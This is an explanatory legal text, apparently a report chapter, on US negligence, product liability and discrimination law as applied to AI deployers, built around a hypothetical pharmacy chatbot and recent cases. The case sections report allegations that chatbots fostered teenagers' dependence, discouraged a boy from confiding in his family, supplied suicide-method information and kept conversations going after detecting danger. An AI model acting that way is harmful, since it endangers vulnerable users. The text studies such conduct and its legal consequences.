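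Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Working radio sets would have brought them weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every rival pharmacy also ran its chatbot without a filter, that would help the defence but would not be enough to win the case. A stronger argument for a deployer is that no custom yet existed and the plaintiff is judging an early decision with hindsight, though this argument will weaken as industry practice becomes established.

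In many states, violating a safety statute without an excuse establishes breach of duty if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the circumstances called for more, because the statute usually sets only a minimum.

Voluntary frameworks fill some of the gap. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly during use. An expert witness for the injured customer could cite that advice against a pharmacy that tested once and never again. But the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the pharmacy could follow every step and still have to persuade a jury that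 3 dangerous answers in 10,000 were acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assess each system's risks and its impact on people, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management process, so a certified pharmacy may still run a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. In court, the certificate is fair evidence that someone was responsible for assessing risks and impacts, and the plaintiff will then ask for the findings.

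A deployer's own policies may be the most awkward evidence it faces. Och notes that plaintiffs can present a stated commitment to best practice as a duty that the company set itself and then failed to meet. Suppose that the pharmacy's AI policy promises that a pharmacist will review every safety complaint within 24 hours, but the log shows that reviews took 19 days on average. The policy proves that the company thought prompt review was important, and suggests that it was affordable.

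Courts sometimes limit this argument. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not in itself negligence, and that breaking a rule that demands more than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence. Without such a limit, a company would be safer in court with a weaker policy. Och advises companies to keep writing AI policies, but to make them realistic and follow them.

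### The Hand formula

Custom and policies show what people did or promised to do. Judges and economists also use a more direct test of whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Learned Hand, the judge from the tugboat case, had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, and he expressed the test as an inequality:

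B < P × L

A company has not taken reasonable care if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without the precaution (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

Suppose tests of the pharmacy's chatbot find 3 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations. Customers hold 2 million conversations with it a year, so it will give about 600 dangerous answers. Most do no damage because the customer asks someone else, ignores the answer or follows it without being hurt. If 1 in 100 causes an injury worth $200,000, the pharmacy can expect 6 injuries and $1.2 million of harm each year. A filter that costs $400,000 a year would stop 80 per cent of the dangerous answers and so avoid $960,000 of harm. Leaving the filter out is careless under the formula because the filter costs less than the harm it would avoid.

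The comparison uses only the $960,000 of expected harm that the filter prevents, because the other $240,000 remains even with the filter in place. The formula would not also require paying pharmacists $500,000 a year to read every conversation, because that would cost more than twice the remaining expected harm.

These figures are less certain than they look. If the 3 dangerous answers came from a single sample of 10,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 8.8 per 10,000. The 1-in-100 figure is probably somebody's estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

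| Assumption changed | Harm the filter avoids each year | Does the formula require the $400,000 filter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $960,000 | Yes |
| 0.6 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations | $192,000 | No |
| 8.8 dangerous answers per 10,000 conversations | $2,816,000 | Yes |
| 1 dangerous answer in 300 causes an injury | $320,000 | No |
| The filter stops 30 per cent | $360,000 | No |

Published safety tests are often poor inputs for such a calculation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. A failure rate on test questions gives P only if customers ask those questions as often as the testers did. The paper suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3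 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of harmful requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and hateful content (95.1 per cent). After the adjustment, the estimated exposure was about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful content.

The formula also needs a value for L, the size of the loss, and the published tests are even less useful for estimating it. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the distinction in just 14 of those. A pharmacy learns almost nothing about L from a test that counts a wrong opening time and a missed drug interaction as one failure each.

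Trial judges seldom give the formula to juries and usually tell them only to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person. Many people also object to weighing a customer's injury against a company's savings, particularly when the customer had no say in the choice.

### The calculation as evidence, and the Ford Pinto memo

Once the pharmacy writes the calculation down, either side can use it, as with the parcel company's test report. If the pharmacy leaves the filter out, the calculation is strong evidence for the plaintiff, because it shows that the company expected about six serious injuries a year and knew of a remedy that cost less than the harm. A calculation showing that a precaution was not worth its cost is more useful to the defence, provided that the company estimated the inputs honestly and checked them again once it had live data.

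Corporate lawyers often cite the Ford Pinto as a reason to avoid such calculations. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, explains that Ford prepared the cost-benefit memo at the centre of the story in 1973 for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The memo covered cars and light trucks across the industry and dealt with leaks after rollovers, whereas the Pinto lawsuits concerned rear-end collisions. It put the cost of preventing these leaks at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, valuing each death at about $200,000, the regulator's own figure. In the popular but mistaken account, which a 1977 article in *Mother Jones* did much to spread, Ford worked out that paying for burn deaths would cost less than an $11 improvement to each Pinto's fuel system, and decided against the improvement.

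In the leading Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the trial judge refused to let the plaintiffs use the memo to support punitive damages. The jury still heard about Ford's own crash tests and about design changes that would have cost a few dollars a car. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The real history is less dramatic than the popular account, but it still shows that a company can face punitive damages if it tests a product, sees it fail and sells it unchanged.

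The legend has some basis in jurors' attitudes. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave accounts of car accidents to nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed costs against risks, even when it had put a high value on life. The scenarios were short and written, with no trial or deliberation, so the size of the effect in a real courtroom is uncertain.

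### What turns carelessness into punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages in addition to compensation, and only for conduct much worse than a lack of care. US states set different tests, and some cap these awards or largely forbid them. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil claim. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, even if the defendant did not intend to hurt anyone.

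Constructive knowledge can establish negligence, but conscious disregard requires that someone actually knew of the danger. In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy was careless if it never tested the chatbot, and probably careless if it tested and an analyst misread the results. But if the head of digital services read that the chatbot missed warfarin interactions, knew that a filter was available, and launched without it to meet a holiday deadline, a jury could find conscious disregard. A test report with her name on the distribution list might be the central document in the case, because it would help show that she knew of the danger.

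In California, a company pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it, approved it afterwards or knowingly employed a dangerous person. A report seen only by the analyst who wrote it therefore carries less risk of punitive damages than one that reached the board. But keeping bad results from executives would be poor protection, because a jury could treat that practice as the executives' own disregard for safety. A company that does not test faces less risk of punitive damages than one that tests and ignores the results, which is one reason people worry that liability discourages testing.

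The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable.

### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

The fullest recent test of these rules against a technology company concerned social media. A young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram some years later. She sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, which her lawyers argued had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression and her distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

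The jurors saw internal Meta documents that the plaintiff's lawyers had obtained through discovery. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that one read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta required users to be at least 13. This second document was damaging because it contained a measurement, which made it difficult for Meta to suggest that it was unaware of younger children on the app.

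Other internal material came out before the verdict. According to an article in the Cobb County Courier, Meta's researchers had raised concerns about Instagram's effect on teenagers' body image and mental health, and employees had compared the platform's effects to drugs and gambling. The employees' remarks are weaker evidence than research findings because they do not measure harm, and a joke about drug dealing may show cynicism or only an unguarded moment.

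Both companies contested causation. They pointed to abuse that Kaley had suffered at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. According to LexBlog, they also argued that no warning would have changed her behaviour, in answer to the claim that they had failed to warn her. But Kaley only had to prove that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the sole or main cause.

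The companies also argued that they had taken care. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and lawyers for both companies pointed to safety features and controls (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). A broader defence is that internal research shows care, since a company indifferent to harm would not pay people to look for it. Zuckerberg had made that argument publicly in 2021, after a former employee leaked some of the research. It is a good argument about the decision to do the research, but a plaintiff can accept it and still ask what the company changed afterwards. To answer that, a deployer needs records that connect a finding to a decision, such as delaying a feature or adding a warning.

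On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found for Kaley. It decided that Meta and Google had both been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and that both had failed to give adequate warning. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) put the question of knowledge in the same terms for Google as for Meta. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent.

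On a separate *Verdict Form*, the jury found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It then added $3 million in punitive damages. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that $2.1 million of this was against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Punitive damages equal to the compensatory award are well within the constitutional limit.

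Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She rejected Meta and Google's defence under Section 230, the federal law on liability for other people's content, because it did not cover the companies' own design choices and she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by the plaintiff's own lawyers, quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Meta acted in conscious disregard of minors' safety. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), a neutral summary, also reports that she found ample support for the punitive award.

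Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Later cases have added little to the law. The next two teenagers whose cases the court had selected for trial settled or dropped their claims. In late October, Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only expected defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

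### The New Mexico verdict against Meta

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe decided a case that New Mexico had brought against Meta. The state sued under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, rather than for negligence, and alleged that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

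The $375 million is a civil penalty based on the number of violations, not on anyone's injury. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* explains. Because a penalty per violation grows with the number of people a company reaches, this kind of claim is especially dangerous for a deployer with millions of customers.

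In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also ordered changes to the platforms, including limits on how chatbots may interact with children. Meta said it would appeal. Later that month it agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion over similar claims, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), and reached a separate agreement with Texas.

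### What carries over to deployers of AI

Some lawyers already treat the verdicts as a guide to AI cases. Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm, reads them as a sign that judges are becoming more willing to apply product liability, including claims over defective design, to digital products and AI systems. The verdicts deserve some caution as precedents, because the appeals are pending and both cases concerned how companies had designed and run social media.

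The general reasoning does carry over to the pharmacy case. Armstrong Teasdale (2026), another law firm, describes the Los Angeles case as applying the old duty to act reasonably to a new technology. That duty doesn't depend on a feature like infinite scroll. A jury in the pharmacy case could face nearly the same questions about what the company knew or should have known, and whether it gave adequate warning. It could also treat the company's internal findings the same way, as proof of when the company learned of a danger.

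A pharmacy that licenses a chatbot has much less control over it than Meta and Google had over their platforms, which they built and could change in any way. The pharmacy cannot retrain the model, so a jury should judge it on the choices it did have: which product to buy, what to let the chatbot answer, whether to add a filter, and when to switch the chatbot off. A deployer that built its own system is much closer to Meta's position.

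The harm also differs. Kaley's case depended on years of compulsive use and on separating the platforms' influence from other influences in her childhood. The pharmacy customer's case involves a single conversation, dose and bleed, so causation is far easier to prove if the chat log survives. The Los Angeles jurors also had to ignore what Kaley saw and consider only how the platforms delivered it. The pharmacy customer's complaint is about the content of the chatbot's answer, so the Los Angeles verdict offers little guidance on how a jury would judge it.

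Users' own conduct may also matter more in some AI cases. *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that courts should take it into account when someone repeatedly and deliberately defeats a system's safeguards. A deployer would naturally support that defence with its logs and red-team reports, which can show what the user did and how well the safeguards normally worked. The defence would not help the pharmacy against a customer who asked an ordinary question and followed the answer.

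## Product liability for AI systems in the United States

The pharmacy customer who bled after following the chatbot's advice could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Under strict product liability, he would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured him. He would not have to prove carelessness, which a negligence claim requires, so a company can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. State courts developed this rule in the 1960s, partly because companies, unlike injured customers, can spread the cost of injuries across their prices.

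Plaintiffs usually plead both strict liability and negligence. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide brought separate claims under each theory for defective design and for failure to warn. Like negligence, product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property.

### The two tests for a design defect

A design defect is a dangerous feature that every copy of a product shares. Courts use two tests for it, and California allows either.

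Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The Raine family relies on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits plaintiffs because jurors can apply it without expert evidence on engineering. However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the California Supreme Court confined it to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The pharmacy customer would argue that anyone expects a pharmacy's chatbot to mention a dangerous combination of two common medicines. The pharmacy could reply that people have no settled expectations about chatbots yet. Under this test, error rates from internal tests matter less than advertising and user research. A survey showing that most customers assumed a pharmacist had checked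 the answers would greatly help the plaintiff.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states, the plaintiff must also identify a feasible safer design. California's rule, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), is more favourable to plaintiffs. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and a company that never tested the design has little evidence to offer.

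Suppose the pharmacy tested the $400,000 filter in February and found that it stopped 80 per cent of dangerous answers while wrongly blocking 2 per cent of harmless questions. The test report would give the customer most of the evidence he needs to argue for a safer design, including its cost. If the filter had blocked 40 per cent of harmless questions, the report would help the pharmacy instead, because the filter would have denied many people useful advice.

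Launch timelines are less direct evidence of a defect. A short test does not prove that a chatbot is defective, because the length of testing does not determine whether it is safe. But if e-mails show that the pharmacy dropped the filter to meet a holiday deadline, the pharmacy will struggle to argue that the filter was unworkable.

Generative AI makes a safer design harder to identify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff may therefore be unable to trace a harmful answer to a particular design decision, which is a serious problem for a claim that the company should have trained the model differently. The problem is much smaller for claims about safeguards around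 the model, such as a filter, an age check or a rule that ends a conversation, because an expert can run the system with and without them.

If a company adds a missing safeguard after an injury, federal courts do not let plaintiffs use that change to prove a defect, though they may admit it if the company disputes that the safeguard was feasible. California's state courts do admit such changes as evidence in strict liability cases.

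### Failure to warn

A product with a sound design can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, when the company distributed the product. As in negligence, a company cannot avoid the duty to warn by failing to investigate a product's risks.

The pharmacy might point to a notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes. The customer would answer that the notice didn't mention blood thinners. If testers had already named warfarin in a report, the report would prove that the pharmacy could have written a specific warning. The customer would still have to persuade the jury that he would have heeded such a warning.

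### When a deployer counts as a seller or manufacturer

Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law includes among these businesses companies that give products away to promote their other business, which could describe a pharmacy with a free chatbot. The table applies only if the AI system is a product, which companies dispute.

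| What the pharmacy does | Its likely position |
|---|---|
| Builds a chatbot and offers it to customers | Manufacturer |
| Buys a chatbot and offers it under the pharmacy's own name | Courts may treat it as the manufacturer |
| Buys a chatbot and changes it in a way that makes it dangerous | Responsible for the defect it introduced |
| Sells a vendor's health app unchanged, under the vendor's name | Seller, with liability that varies by state |
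| Uses a vendor's software to plan staff shifts | User of someone else's product |

The second row follows from the "apparent manufacturer" rule, under which a company that distributes another firm's product as its own is liable as if it had made it. The third is harder to apply to AI, because a deployer can change a chatbot's behaviour without any engineering. It might tell the chatbot to keep answers short and leave out caveats, connect it to an outdated drug database, or switch off the vendor's filter. Courts have not settled which of these changes count as modifying the product. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to sue the business that brands and deploys a system as well as the model's developer. It advises companies to record the model version, prompts, data sources and safety settings in use at any given time. These records would show who introduced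 a fault.

States differ most in how they treat ordinary sellers. Some hold every business in the chain of distribution strictly liable. Texas generally protects a seller that did not make the product, with exceptions that include sellers that altered the product or actually knew of the defect. Under a rule like this, a retailer that tests an app, finds a dangerous fault and sells the app anyway loses a defence that it would have kept if it had never tested.

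Strict liability normally does not apply to a company that only uses a product in its own work. California courts have applied this reasoning to hospitals, which they regard as providing treatment rather than selling the devices used in it. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court also exempted pharmacies from strict liability for prescription drugs, because a pharmacist who dispenses them is mainly providing a professional service. The pharmacy would certainly cite that case. The customer could respond, with good reason, that no pharmacist took part in his conversation. If the court rejected that argument, he could still sue the pharmacy for negligence and the vendor for the defect.

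### Whether software and chatbot answers are products

The restatement defines a product as tangible property, but extends the term to things such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous species. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. Both sides in AI cases can draw on the decision, since a chatbot that answers medical questions, for example, resembles both the book and the software.

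Plaintiffs respond by challenging a system's features rather than its words, citing missing age checks, weak crisis responses or a design that encourages dependence. Courts have split over this approach in social media cases. National Law Review contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California court found that Facebook was closer to a service than a product, while a federal court examined each disputed feature separately. The Los Angeles court that later tried Kaley's case held that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims continue. Kaley won a $6 million verdict without establishing that the platforms were products.

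AI companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the public's right to receive it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, comparing a suit against it to failed cases over music, films and video games. The comparison is strongest when the complaint is about ideas a chatbot expressed. It is weaker against a demand for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot tells adults. The First Amendment defence is still being argued in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow has told the federal court that free speech cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

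Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for chatbot companies than for social media companies, because a chatbot composes its own answers, whereas social media posts are written by users. A chatbot company could argue that the answers only rework other people's text from the training data, but that would require a very broad reading of the statute. Judge Kuhl rejected the defence even for social media companies in Kaley's case, first in a *Minute Order* (2026) before the trial and again after the verdict.

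### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida issued the first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, claiming among other things that the app was defective.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case against Character Technologies proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design features rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarised this as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech, but Conway left that question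 open.

The ruling also kept Google in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, the plaintiffs allege that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and had actual knowledge of the dangers. A company further up the supply chain can thus face a claim because of what it knew about a product it did not sell.

In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

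### The California cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it before a competing Google product.

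Fortune (2025) describes what may be the family's strongest allegation, that OpenAI's own systems detected how serious the conversations were as they happened but did not end them. If the logs confirm this, they support the argument that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI already had a working detector and needed only to connect it to a response.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product. The argument about referrals addresses design, and the one about his earlier suicidal thoughts addresses causation. But a jury could take the referrals as proof that the safeguard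 worked, or that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

Other families make similar allegations about testing. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her in Connecticut, alleges that Altman overrode safety objections. According to Fortune (2025), it also accuses Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, of approving the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that testing "had been truncated". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs will request safety evaluations and red-team reports, which could help them prove these allegations.

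In February 2026 a court order consolidated twelve ChatGPT product liability cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, including five wrongful death claims concerning people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more private suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix describe these suits and the separate actions by state attorneys general.

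By 1 December 2026, the group of cases against OpenAI had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court accepts this argument, the strict liability claims would fail but the negligence claims would remain. As of early December, neither a ruling on that question nor a trial date had been reported.

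A federal judge may address this question first. Soelberg also killed himself, and his estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause that case during the state litigation, which he doubted would resolve everything in dispute (Daily Journal, 2026).

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest verdict in this area concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to find his phone, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and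 had exaggerated what it could do.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, or 82 per cent of the company's $243 million total.

The parties also disputed Tesla's handling of the crash data. Minutes after the collision, the car sent Tesla a detailed record of it and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla later acknowledged that its servers had held a copy. Its lawyers called the handling clumsy but denied hiding anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the danger ahead but had not warned McGee in time. The delay in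 producing the data also gave them grounds to question Tesla's candour.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site. They rely on a Florida cap and argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The result may depend on which compensatory figure the court uses. The punitive award is about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which is under the cap, but 4.7 times Tesla's share. Applying the cap to Tesla's share would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

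Tesla is a manufacturer that designed Autopilot, wrote the warnings and collected the data. A delivery company that ran a fleet of Teslas would be a user of the product and would more likely face claims over how it trained and supervised its drivers.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would replace part of this uncertainty with a federal rule. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products.

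A separate section of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A pharmacy that switched off the vendor's filter might well have substantially modified the system, but one that ran the chatbot as supplied probably would not have. The second pharmacy could still be liable under state law, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

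The bill gained more cosponsors in March 2026 but has not become law. Its latest recorded action is still its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

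## Discrimination claims and the statistics that decide them

The rejected warehouse applicant in the parcel company example would sue under discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover disability and age, though the age protection applies only to people aged 40 or over. Similar laws apply to housing and credit. Plaintiffs can bring two kinds of claim under these laws, and a company's knowledge of its own test results matters much more in one than in the other.

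### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Intentional discrimination, also called disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A company can do this through software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

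A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. Black workers were far less likely than white workers to meet these requirements, and white employees who had never met them were doing the work well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements unless they relate to job performance, and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

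Most AI cases rely on disparate impact because plaintiffs can rarely prove that anyone wanted the unequal result. Derek Mobley, who sued the hiring-software vendor Workday, argued that the company knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but let him seek to revive them if discovery produced evidence of intent.

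A bias audit with bad results is therefore less damaging here than in negligence, where knowing of a danger can be enough. It is evidence of intent only when combined with other evidence, such as an e-mail showing that a manager kept the graduation-year field because it screened out older people.

The distinction also affects how much a plaintiff can recover. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can obtain back pay and a court order, but not punitive damages or compensation for distress. The federal age statute does not allow punitive damages, but it doubles back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The warehouse applicant would use the 3 March report to argue for doubled back pay, and would need a state law to seek punitive damages.

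Correcting a gap also carries legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven intentionally discriminated when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored minority candidates. An employer may do that only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Title VII also forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Organisations have good reason to test before launch, because removing a field or retraining a model before anyone relies on its scores is much easier to defend than changing results afterwards.

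### The three steps of an impact case

The plaintiff must first prove that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove business necessity, meaning that the practice is related to the job and consistent with the needs of the business. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a less unequal effect.

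| What has to be proved | What an audit can give the plaintiff | What an audit can give the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect (by the plaintiff) | Selection rates for each group, and sometimes the field that causes the gap | Evidence that the gap is small, or no larger than chance would produce |
| Business necessity (by the deployer) | Evidence that scores predict performance badly, or worse for one group | Evidence that high scorers do the job better, if the audit includes such a study |
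| Less discriminatory alternative (by the plaintiff) | A version with a smaller gap that the deployer turned down | A list of the alternatives tried and why each fell short |

Federal age discrimination cases are easier for employers to defend. The employer has to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it can win even if a less discriminatory alternative existed. Testing can still matter. Under a 2012 regulation from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, an employer's efforts to assess and reduce harm to older workers were relevant to whether it had acted reasonably.

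### Measuring unequal effect

The simplest measure is the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's rate signals adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Four federal agencies adopted this rule in 1978 in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic origin, but experts often apply the same calculation to age.

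A significance test measures whether chance could explain the gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together, the gap in standard deviations is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

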